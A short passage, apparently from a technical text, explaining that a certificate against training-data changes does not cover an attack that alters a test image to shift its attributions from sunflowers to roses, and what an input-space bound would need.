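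Even with wider intervals, the certificate would not stop the attack that replaced the sunflower photograph's citations with roses, because it covers changes to the training data and that attack altered the test input. A similar calculation could bound how much a score changes when the input's features move by a given natural distance. The defender would still need to know how far a small change in the pixels can move those features, and no published certificate for citations appears to include this step.
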